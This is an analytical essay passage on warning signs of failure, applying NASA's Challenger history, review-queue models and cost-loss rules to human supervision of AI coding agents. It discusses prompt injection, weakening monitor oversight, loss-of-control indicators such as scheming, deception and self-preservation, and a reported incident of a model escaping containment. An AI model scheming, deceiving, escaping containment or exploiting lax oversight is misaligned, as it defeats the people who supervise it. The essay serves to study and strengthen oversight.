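In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" path to existential catastrophe, in which smaller harms from many AI systems gradually make society less resilient until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most accounts of existential risk from AI instead involve a sudden takeover by a very powerful system. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and governments busy with crises at home fail to organise a joint response.

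Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to serve its citizens. Supporting people who have lost their jobs can also backfire, by making them dependent on a state that no longer needs their labour.

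Nobody has shown that the loss of human influence has a threshold. Kasirzadeh cites work on tipping points in ecology and climate, but she leaves the evaluation of thresholds for AI to other work and calls early warning signals an open question. Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds among the topics that need research. Human influence might instead decline smoothly, like the dwindling population described earlier, and grow back if conditions improved. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call the loss "effectively irreversible", which means that undoing the cause would not undo the damage. A system that has passed a fold behaves that way, but only if amplifying feedback has overcome restoring feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure the strength of either.

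In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both papers include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. The objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protest but expect AI to weaken them. But Jedlička is right that resistance could slow or reverse the decline, and at different times in different countries, so a single date for the loss of control would be nearly meaningless.

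Kasirzadeh answers the charge of unpredictability by arguing that a complex account helps people decide what to monitor. Monitoring a whole society is hard. People who supervise AI agents at work are an easier place to start, because some of what they approve, reject and overlook can be counted.

### How a warning becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how safety standards can slip without anyone deciding to abandon them. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a booster rocket's joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), and it was 36 °F (2 °C)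 at liftoff.

Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, which had come to allow O-ring damage. She had expected to find managers breaking rules. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she explains that engineers examined the first case of O-ring erosion and thought they understood it. The next few launches went well, and then the erosion came back. Because the backup seals held, NASA waived its requirements and kept flying. Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

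The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew, but a fleet with a 3 percent chance of disaster on every flight would get through 24 flights about half the time. The erosion was more informative because it showed that the first seal was not working as intended. But each time NASA accepted some erosion, it took worse erosion to cause alarm, and if the alarm threshold moves with the readings, they may never cross it.

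Vaughan's account shows how a safety margin can disappear unnoticed, but not how often this leads to disaster. Sociologists seldom write books about organisations that relaxed a rule and avoided disaster, so the cases we hear about are biased in the same way as a sample containing only lakes that collapsed.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Rehberger argues that companies let agents act on unreliable output because it "worked last time", and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

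The comparison is apt except on timing. The O-rings came back from earlier flights with visible damage, whereas an agent that is open to prompt injection may show no damage until somebody attacks it. The date of a failure then depends on the attacker as well as on how far standards have slipped. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had been worrying about the same problem, drew attention to Rehberger's essay. Willison (2026) recalls predicting "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, though he would like to be wrong. His forecast has a clear deadline, but it rests on his judgment of how vulnerable the agents are.

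### More trust or better-aimed checking

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. In early 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
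|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The first row suggests that people check less as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic's preferred interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step but still watch the work and intervene when it matters.

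Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives this second reading some support. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Users whom a language model rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Users who delegate more can therefore also be better at correcting problems, although finishing a task doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous action.

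The interruptions don't settle whether oversight is weakening. In a sample of 500,000, 32 percent were to supply missing context or corrections, while 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the first figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupted about 3 percent of turns to add context or correct the agent. That would be excellent if 4 percent of turns needed it and poor if 30 percent did, and nobody knows which is closer. The comparison between new and experienced users also doesn't follow the same people over time. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

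### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

A more direct way to measure checking is to plant an error and see who catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

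The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less closely because it usually works. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this form of complacency "approval fatigue". The fatigue seems to depend on what people are asked to check. Real users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents.

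The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case the measured decline in attention is larger than the real one. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new product setting, auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length. Willison finds it easy to believe that auto mode works better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

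A small decline in a good safeguard can do more damage than the near-total loss of a bad one, because the dangerous commands that run are the ones the safeguard misses. If reviewers pay less attention and their catch rate falls from 17 to 5 percent, the number of dangerous commands that run rises by only about a seventh. If the classifier's catch rate fell by the same 12 points, from 89 to 77 percent, the number would double.

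Users had also been turning off some of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, every active user would have such a rule after about a year, but this doesn't predict when a failure would happen. The trend also didn't last, because in August Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, and auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. As with the boreholes at Brienz, a human decision changed how the slow variable developed.

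Handing the checks to software doesn't stop oversight from slowly weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening too.

### A review queue

When agents work for hours without asking permission, people mostly check the finished product, and the amount to check keeps growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merges. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before merging.) The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of working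 days, a contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

An invented example shows what this can do to a team of reviewers. Suppose the team can review C = 100 items a day, and A items arrive on an average day, at random times. Reviews also vary randomly in length. Let Pₙ be the share of the time when n items are waiting or under review. In the long run, the number of items goes up from n to n + 1 as often as it comes back down, so

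A·Pₙ = C·Pₙ₊₁

Each state is therefore less common than the one before by the factor A/C, and the mean number of items works out at A/(C − A). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the mean time an item spends in the system:

W = 1/(C − A)

| Arrivals per day | Mean items in the system | Mean time in the system | Average time to clear 50 extra items | Lifetime of the slowest fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
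| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days | 2.5 days | 0.9 days |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 days | 10 days | 16 days |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day | 50 days | 398 days |

At 100 arrivals a day, the queue has no steady state and grows without limit. Recovery slows as arrivals approach that level, much as in critical slowing down, but the warning comes earlier. Cutting spare capacity from 20 reviews a day to 5 makes the slowest fluctuations last 17 times as long. In the fold model, cutting the margin to a quarter would only halve the recovery rate.

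The queue also allows a forecast of when arrivals will reach capacity, because 1/W equals C − A and so falls in a straight line if arrivals grow steadily. If they grow by one item a day each month, 1/W drops from 20 to 5 in 15 months and reaches zero five months later. But waiting times are noisy near the end. At 95 arrivals a day, a month of records gives the mean number of items with a standard error of about 14, when the true mean is 19. Counting the arrivals for that month would give the daily rate to within about 2, so a manager who can measure the slow variable directly should do that.

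### When reviewers skim

All this assumes that reviewers spend as long on each item as before. If they read faster under pressure, the queue stays short. Suppose they always speed up just enough to maintain spare capacity of 20 reviews a day. Suppose also that 5 percent of items contain an error, that a reviewer who takes the normal time catches 90 percent of the errors, and that the share missed rises exponentially as the time spent on each item falls.

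| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Review time per item | Errors caught | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 100% of normal | 90% | 0.4 |
| 95 | 0.05 days | 87% | 86% | 0.6 |
| 160 | 0.05 days | 56% | 72% | 2.2 |

By the last row, arrivals have doubled and missed errors have increased more than fivefold, but a manager who watches only the waiting time sees no change.

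Real teams may be doing some of both. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, used data from 22,000 developers for its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). It reports that the median review time has increased fivefold and that 31 percent more pull requests are merged without any review. The second figure is hard to interpret because the unreviewed share would have fallen if the total number of pull requests grew by more than 31 percent.

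Skimming can also create a tipping point if missed errors come back as extra work. If each missed error creates g new items to review, such as bug reports and repairs, and reviewers catch nothing, each item leads to 0.05g more on average. With g at 10, the total workload rises smoothly as new work increases. With g at 25, the workload has no steady state once about 118 new items arrive each day, and repairs then create more repairs than the team can keep up with. The behavior changes at g = 20, which is a very high number of repairs for one error, so most teams are probably below it. Faros reports that incidents per pull request have more than tripled, which is consistent with missed errors coming back but doesn't give a value for g.

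### Four things to measure

The most useful indicator is probably the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, because it doesn't depend on how many errors the agent makes. Planting errors is like giving a system a small, deliberate push to measure its recovery rate. However, it takes many tests. If the true catch rate fell from 90 to 80 percent between two months, 50 planted errors a month would often be too few to detect the drop, because the measured difference would have a standard error of 7 points. With 200 a month, the standard error would fall to 3.5 points, but at 95 arrivals a day the planted errors would add about 7 percent to the reviewers' workload. Reviewers who know about the test may also become more careful, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

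A second indicator is the time reviewers take to catch and correct an error, the human counterpart of an agent's self-repair. The average time can mislead because it leaves out errors that nobody catches. Suppose reviewers find half of all errors within an hour and the other half after a week. If they stop finding the slow half, the average drops from about three and a half days to under an hour, even though oversight has become worse. Measuring the share of all planted errors still uncorrected after a day, a week and a month avoids this problem, and amounts to estimating the survival function of an error.

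The override rate, meaning the share of the agent's proposals that people reject or change, is much easier to collect. But it mixes up the agent and the reviewer. If people never reject good proposals, then

override rate = share of bad proposals × share of those caught

An override rate of 3 percent could mean that 4 percent of proposals are bad and reviewers catch three quarters of them, or that 30 percent are bad and reviewers catch a tenth. The rate can fall because the agent is improving or because the reviewers are tiring. Variance in a lake can likewise change for different reasons. Planting errors among the proposals would separate the two causes by measuring only the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch.

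Review time per item could reveal skimming if it measures the time people spend reading. The time from submission to approval includes waiting, so it can rise while reading time falls. Reading time can also fall for harmless reasons, such as smaller changes or better summaries.

### Watching the model or watching the reviewers

Most indicators that policy researchers have proposed for loss of control are of a different kind. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these, through isolated and repeated incidents in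 real use, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

All seven levels describe the model, and those below level 5 depend mostly on what people have noticed. If 40 incidents happen in a year and people notice half, they count 20. If 80 happen the next year and people notice a fifth, they count 16, and the situation seems to have improved. So an analyst can't interpret the warning level without also knowing how good the oversight is. Knowing only the quality of oversight isn't enough either, because a team with excellent reviewers may still be in danger if its model has begun to hide what it does. The levels also have no times attached, so an analyst can use them to rank how serious things are but not to estimate how long it will take to get from level 3 to level 5.

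### What the oversight data can support

These indicators are far from passing the honey bee study's three tests of plausibility, detectability and predictive utility. Oversight plausibly weakens gradually, and the planted commands suggest that this can happen within a single session. It is much less clear that the weakening leads to a tipping point. In the queue, that depends on whether reviewers skim and how much work each missed error creates.

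Detectability varies a great deal between the indicators:

| Indicator | Available data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | One experiment by Anthropic with paid testers | Repeated tests of the same people in their ordinary work |
| Time to catch and correct | No comparable figures | Errors whose starting time somebody knows |
| Override rate | Anthropic's figures for permission requests (3%) and plans (39%) | The share of proposals that were actually bad |
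| Review time per item | Median review time from Faros | Reading time separated from waiting time |

None of the indicators has passed the third test. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode is safer, though users may choose it for different work. The comparison doesn't show whether a falling catch rate or a shrinking review time comes before a serious failure, or by how long.

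To test whether indicators of weakening oversight predict serious failures, researchers would have to record them in many teams, including those where nothing goes wrong. If one team in twenty had a serious failure each year, following 200 teams for a year would yield about ten failures. That would be enough for rough estimates of the AUC and false-alarm rate, but ten lead times would be too few to predict with much precision when the next team will fail, especially if companies keep changing how their agents ask for approval.

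## Deciding what to do with an uncertain warning

People who run dams, villages or teams of AI agents can't wait for a study of 200 teams, so they have to act on alarms whose error rates they know only roughly. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even from a good detector.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a type of system has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its alarm has an 80 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 such systems, 20 will fail, and the alarm will sound for 16 of them. It will also sound for 98 of the 980 that won't fail. The chance of failure after an alarm is therefore 16 in 114, or about 14 percent. Confusing this chance with the 80 percent detection rate is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Without an alarm, the chance of failure is 4 in 886, or about 0.45 percent.

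The arithmetic is easier with odds, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. The odds start at 1 to 49, and an alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 8. With perfect detection, an alarm would mean only a 17 percent chance of failure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1.6 percent, with detection unchanged, would make that chance about 50 percent, so for rare failures it is usually better to reduce false alarms first.

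A second alarm of the same quality would multiply the odds by 8 again and bring the chance to 57 percent, but only if the two alarms' errors are independent. Alarms based on variance and autocorrelation from the same record don't meet this condition, because a single run of unusual shocks can raise both measures.

### The cost-loss rule

Whether 14 percent is enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Let p be the probability of failure, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is worthwhile if C is less than pL, or

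p > C/L

Suppose a failure costs $10 million and a timely response prevents all of it. The owner should act on the alarm if the response is a $500,000 repair, which makes C/L 5 percent, but ignore it if the response is a $3 million shutdown, which makes C/L 30 percent. On average, ignoring every alarm costs $200,000 per system per year, while acting on every alarm costs $97,000 with the repair and $382,000 with the shutdown.

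This alarm is useful only to owners whose C/L is between 0.45 and 14 percent. Owners with a lower C/L should act even when the alarm is silent, and those with a higher C/L should ignore it.

The rule also shows where to set an alarm's threshold. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, a honey bee study, used the threshold that best balanced detections against false alarms. If that means the largest gap between the two rates, the choice minimises average cost only when C/L equals the share of systems that fail. About half of the hives collapsed, so the threshold would suit a treatment that costs about half of what it saves. A beekeeper with a cheaper treatment should accept more false alarms, and the researchers suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could be useful. If the treatment is cheap enough, though, the beekeeper should treat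 every hive.

The rule works best for people who face many similar decisions, because it compares averages. Someone who could not survive even one such loss has good reason to act at a lower probability.

### Time spent under alarm

A false-alarm rate is hard to define for a continuously monitored fault or volcano, because a quiet decade doesn't contain a definite number of non-events to count. The error diagram, which the geophysicist George Molchan developed around 1990 for earthquake prediction, uses time instead of a count of non-events. It plots the share of events missed against the share of time spent under alarm.

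On a plot of the share of events missed against the share of time on alarm, a forecaster who never sounds an alarm is in the top left corner, and one who always does is in the bottom right. Random alarms fall, on average, on the straight line between these corners, so a random alarm that is on 10 percent of the time misses 90 percent of events. A skilful forecaster gets below the line. Sornette and Johansen's Hong Kong test was far below it, with alarms that covered 7.5 percent of the two-month periods and missed one crash in six, but they had based their criteria partly on the same crashes. Earthquakes cluster, so an alarm that stays on for a week after each one also falls below the line. A fair test therefore compares a new method with a simple rule like this.

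The best point on the diagram depends on costs. In this invented example, a failure comes once in 50 years on average and costs $10 million unless an alarm is on at the time:

| Alarm setting | Time under alarm | Failures missed | Average yearly cost if alarms cost $1 million a year | The same if alarms cost $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 0% | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict | 5% | 40% | $130,000 | $90,000 |
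| Loose | 15% | 15% | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Always on | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

### Lead time against response time

A warning helps only if its lead time is longer than the response time, which includes noticing the alarm, deciding what to do and doing it. If 4 of the 16 correct alarms in the first example come too late, only 12 of the 114 alarms come early enough to prevent a failure. The probability to compare with C/L is then 10.5 percent instead of 14.

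An island that starts planning an evacuation only after a warning may need months of lead time instead of a day. La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to explode in July 1976 after a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports that the prefect, who represented the French state on the island, ordered a full evacuation of the area at risk at 8:40 a.m. on 15 August. About 33,600 people had already left over the previous three days, and the remaining 40,000 were out by 9 p.m. with no injuries. But the prefect had asked for an evacuation plan the previous November, and it took four and a half months to produce.

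Stopping a computer program can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The steps before that decision may take far longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in an incident that September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. Even if the stop had worked, shortening it from 35 seconds to 5 would have made little difference after a delay of up to 18 minutes.

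OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. This will cause some unnecessary stops, but it is sensible when a pause does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. It would be much harder to defend evacuating people whenever a seismometer broke.

### A date, a probability or a trigger

A forecast date is the easiest kind of warning to plan around but the hardest to produce, because the forecaster needs to model both the remaining margin and how fast it will shrink. On 23 April 1976, the head of the Guadeloupe observatory thought nothing was likely to happen for four months. A week later, he thought an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued. The first explosion came on 8 July, as the second forecast had predicted. People may also take the passing of a forecast date as an all-clear. At Brienz, the rock fell 13 days after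 the official window had closed.

Forecasters can give a rolling probability, the chance of failure within a fixed period such as the next three months, and update it as evidence comes in. They don't have to assume how the slow variable will change over decades, but they do need many comparable cases to check that events they call 40 percent likely happen about 40 percent of the time. Volcanoes rarely provide enough cases. Hincks and colleagues therefore had seven volcanologists estimate quantities such as the chance that the ground would deform if magma had risen at depth. They combined the answers in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked causes and observations with a probability for each link. Using only the observations available on 31 August 1976, the network gave about a 40 percent chance of a magmatic eruption or blast and a 50 percent chance of no eruption.

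Decision-makers may not want an answer like that. On 10 August, a visiting expert had estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 percent chance of a large eruption, for a combined probability of 12.5 percent. Six days later, the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, say the authorities expected one clear answer from scientists. In May, the French president had asked for a policy of zero risk. Under the cost-loss rule, that means acting at any probability above zero, so people evacuated from an active volcano could never return home.

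A trigger agreed in advance requires less of the forecaster during the crisis. People choose a measurable quantity and a threshold, as the authorities at Preonzo did with the slope's speed and as PREWARN does with its alarm thresholds. They can then argue about costs before the crisis begins. But they still need some evidence about where to set the threshold, and a trigger fails if the instruments show no significant change before the break, as happened at Brumadinho.

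People may also fail to follow the plan. After the first explosion on Guadeloupe, the authorities did not activate even the first alert level of their plan, and 25,000 people fled on their own. Triggers described in words are easier to dispute than measurements, such as a speed in millimetres a day. OpenAI's published safety policy commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk. That level includes carrying out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts think OpenAI may already have passed its own limit.

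The most practical approach is probably to use a probability and the cost-loss rule to choose a trigger for starting the response, and to agree on another for ending it. A date can help with logistics, but people shouldn't go home just because it has passed.

### The price of a false alarm

La Soufrière exploded 26 times between July 1976 and March 1977, but the magmatic eruption that scientists feared never came, and nobody died. The evacuation officially ended on 15 December 1976. Hincks and colleagues put its cost at about $342 million, or roughly $4,600 per evacuee, not counting livestock and uninsured belongings.

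The decision to evacuate still looks reasonable under the cost-loss rule. At the visiting expert's estimate of 12.5 percent, the evacuation was worthwhile if it would have avoided a loss of at least $2.7 billion. If a large eruption would have killed a tenth of the 73,600 people ordered out, that threshold works out to about $370,000 per life, or around $2 million in today's money, well below the value US agencies now put on a life. Hincks and colleagues also conclude that the evidence could have supported the evacuation.

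That doesn't justify every day of the evacuation. It cost nearly $3 million a day on average, so the authorities needed to keep asking whether the remaining risk justified the cost. A main reason for fearing an eruption was that scientists thought the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, a sign of rising magma. Other laboratories found none in September, and later research traced the supposedly fresh material to an eruption in 1530. The authorities did reopen some areas in stages from September.

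The evacuation also damaged public trust. Komorowski and colleagues report that part of the population still considers it unnecessary or greatly exaggerated, and that the crisis left people distrustful of science from mainland France. Some believe its real aim was to move business from the evacuated capital, Basse-Terre, to the port of Pointe-à-Pitre. That shift had begun before the eruption, and the evacuation reinforced it.

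It is hard to tell how much of this distrust came from the false alarm, because two prominent scientists, Claude Allègre and Haroun Tazieff, also fought over the danger in the press and on television, and many islanders already resented being governed from Paris. Komorowski and colleagues think that gas and ash made it necessary to evacuate the nearest areas anyway, so "false alarm" is too simple a description. The crisis also brought more money for monitoring volcanoes, and its lessons helped manage the 1979 eruption on nearby St Vincent. Still, anyone using the cost-loss rule should count lost trust as part of C, because people who feel misled may not evacuate next time.

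### Adding margin instead of forecasting

Operators can also make the system stronger and worry less about when it will fail. In the fold model, doubling the margin can make the average time to collapse hundreds of times longer. Extra margin protects against sudden shocks that give no warning, and it doesn't depend on anyone responding in time.

Suppose strengthening the system whose failure would cost $10 million cuts its yearly chance of failure from 2 to 0.5 percent. That saves an average of $150,000 a year, before the cost of the work, whereas responding to alarms with the $500,000 repair saves $103,000. After the strengthening, an alarm means only a 4 percent chance of failure, which is below the 5 percent needed to justify even the repair.

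At Brumadinho, Vale could have added a margin of safety by moving the canteen. Suppose a collapse would have killed 100 people there, and we value each life at $5 million. Vale estimated the chance of a collapse at 1 in 5,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $100,000 a year. A permanent move would have been worthwhile if it cost less than $100,000 a year, even without a forecast of when the dam would fail. If the true risk was higher, a more expensive move would have been worthwhile too.

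But nobody can strengthen everything, and warnings help people choose where to start. If the owner of the 1,000 systems can strengthen only 114 of them, a random selection will include about two of the 20 that are going to fail, while the 114 with an alarm will include 16. An alarm that is wrong six times out of seven can therefore still be very valuable for deciding where to add margin, even if it doesn't give a date.

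People also have to keep monitoring a system after strengthening it, because they may use up the extra margin, as NASA did when it relied on the shuttle's backup seals to keep flying.
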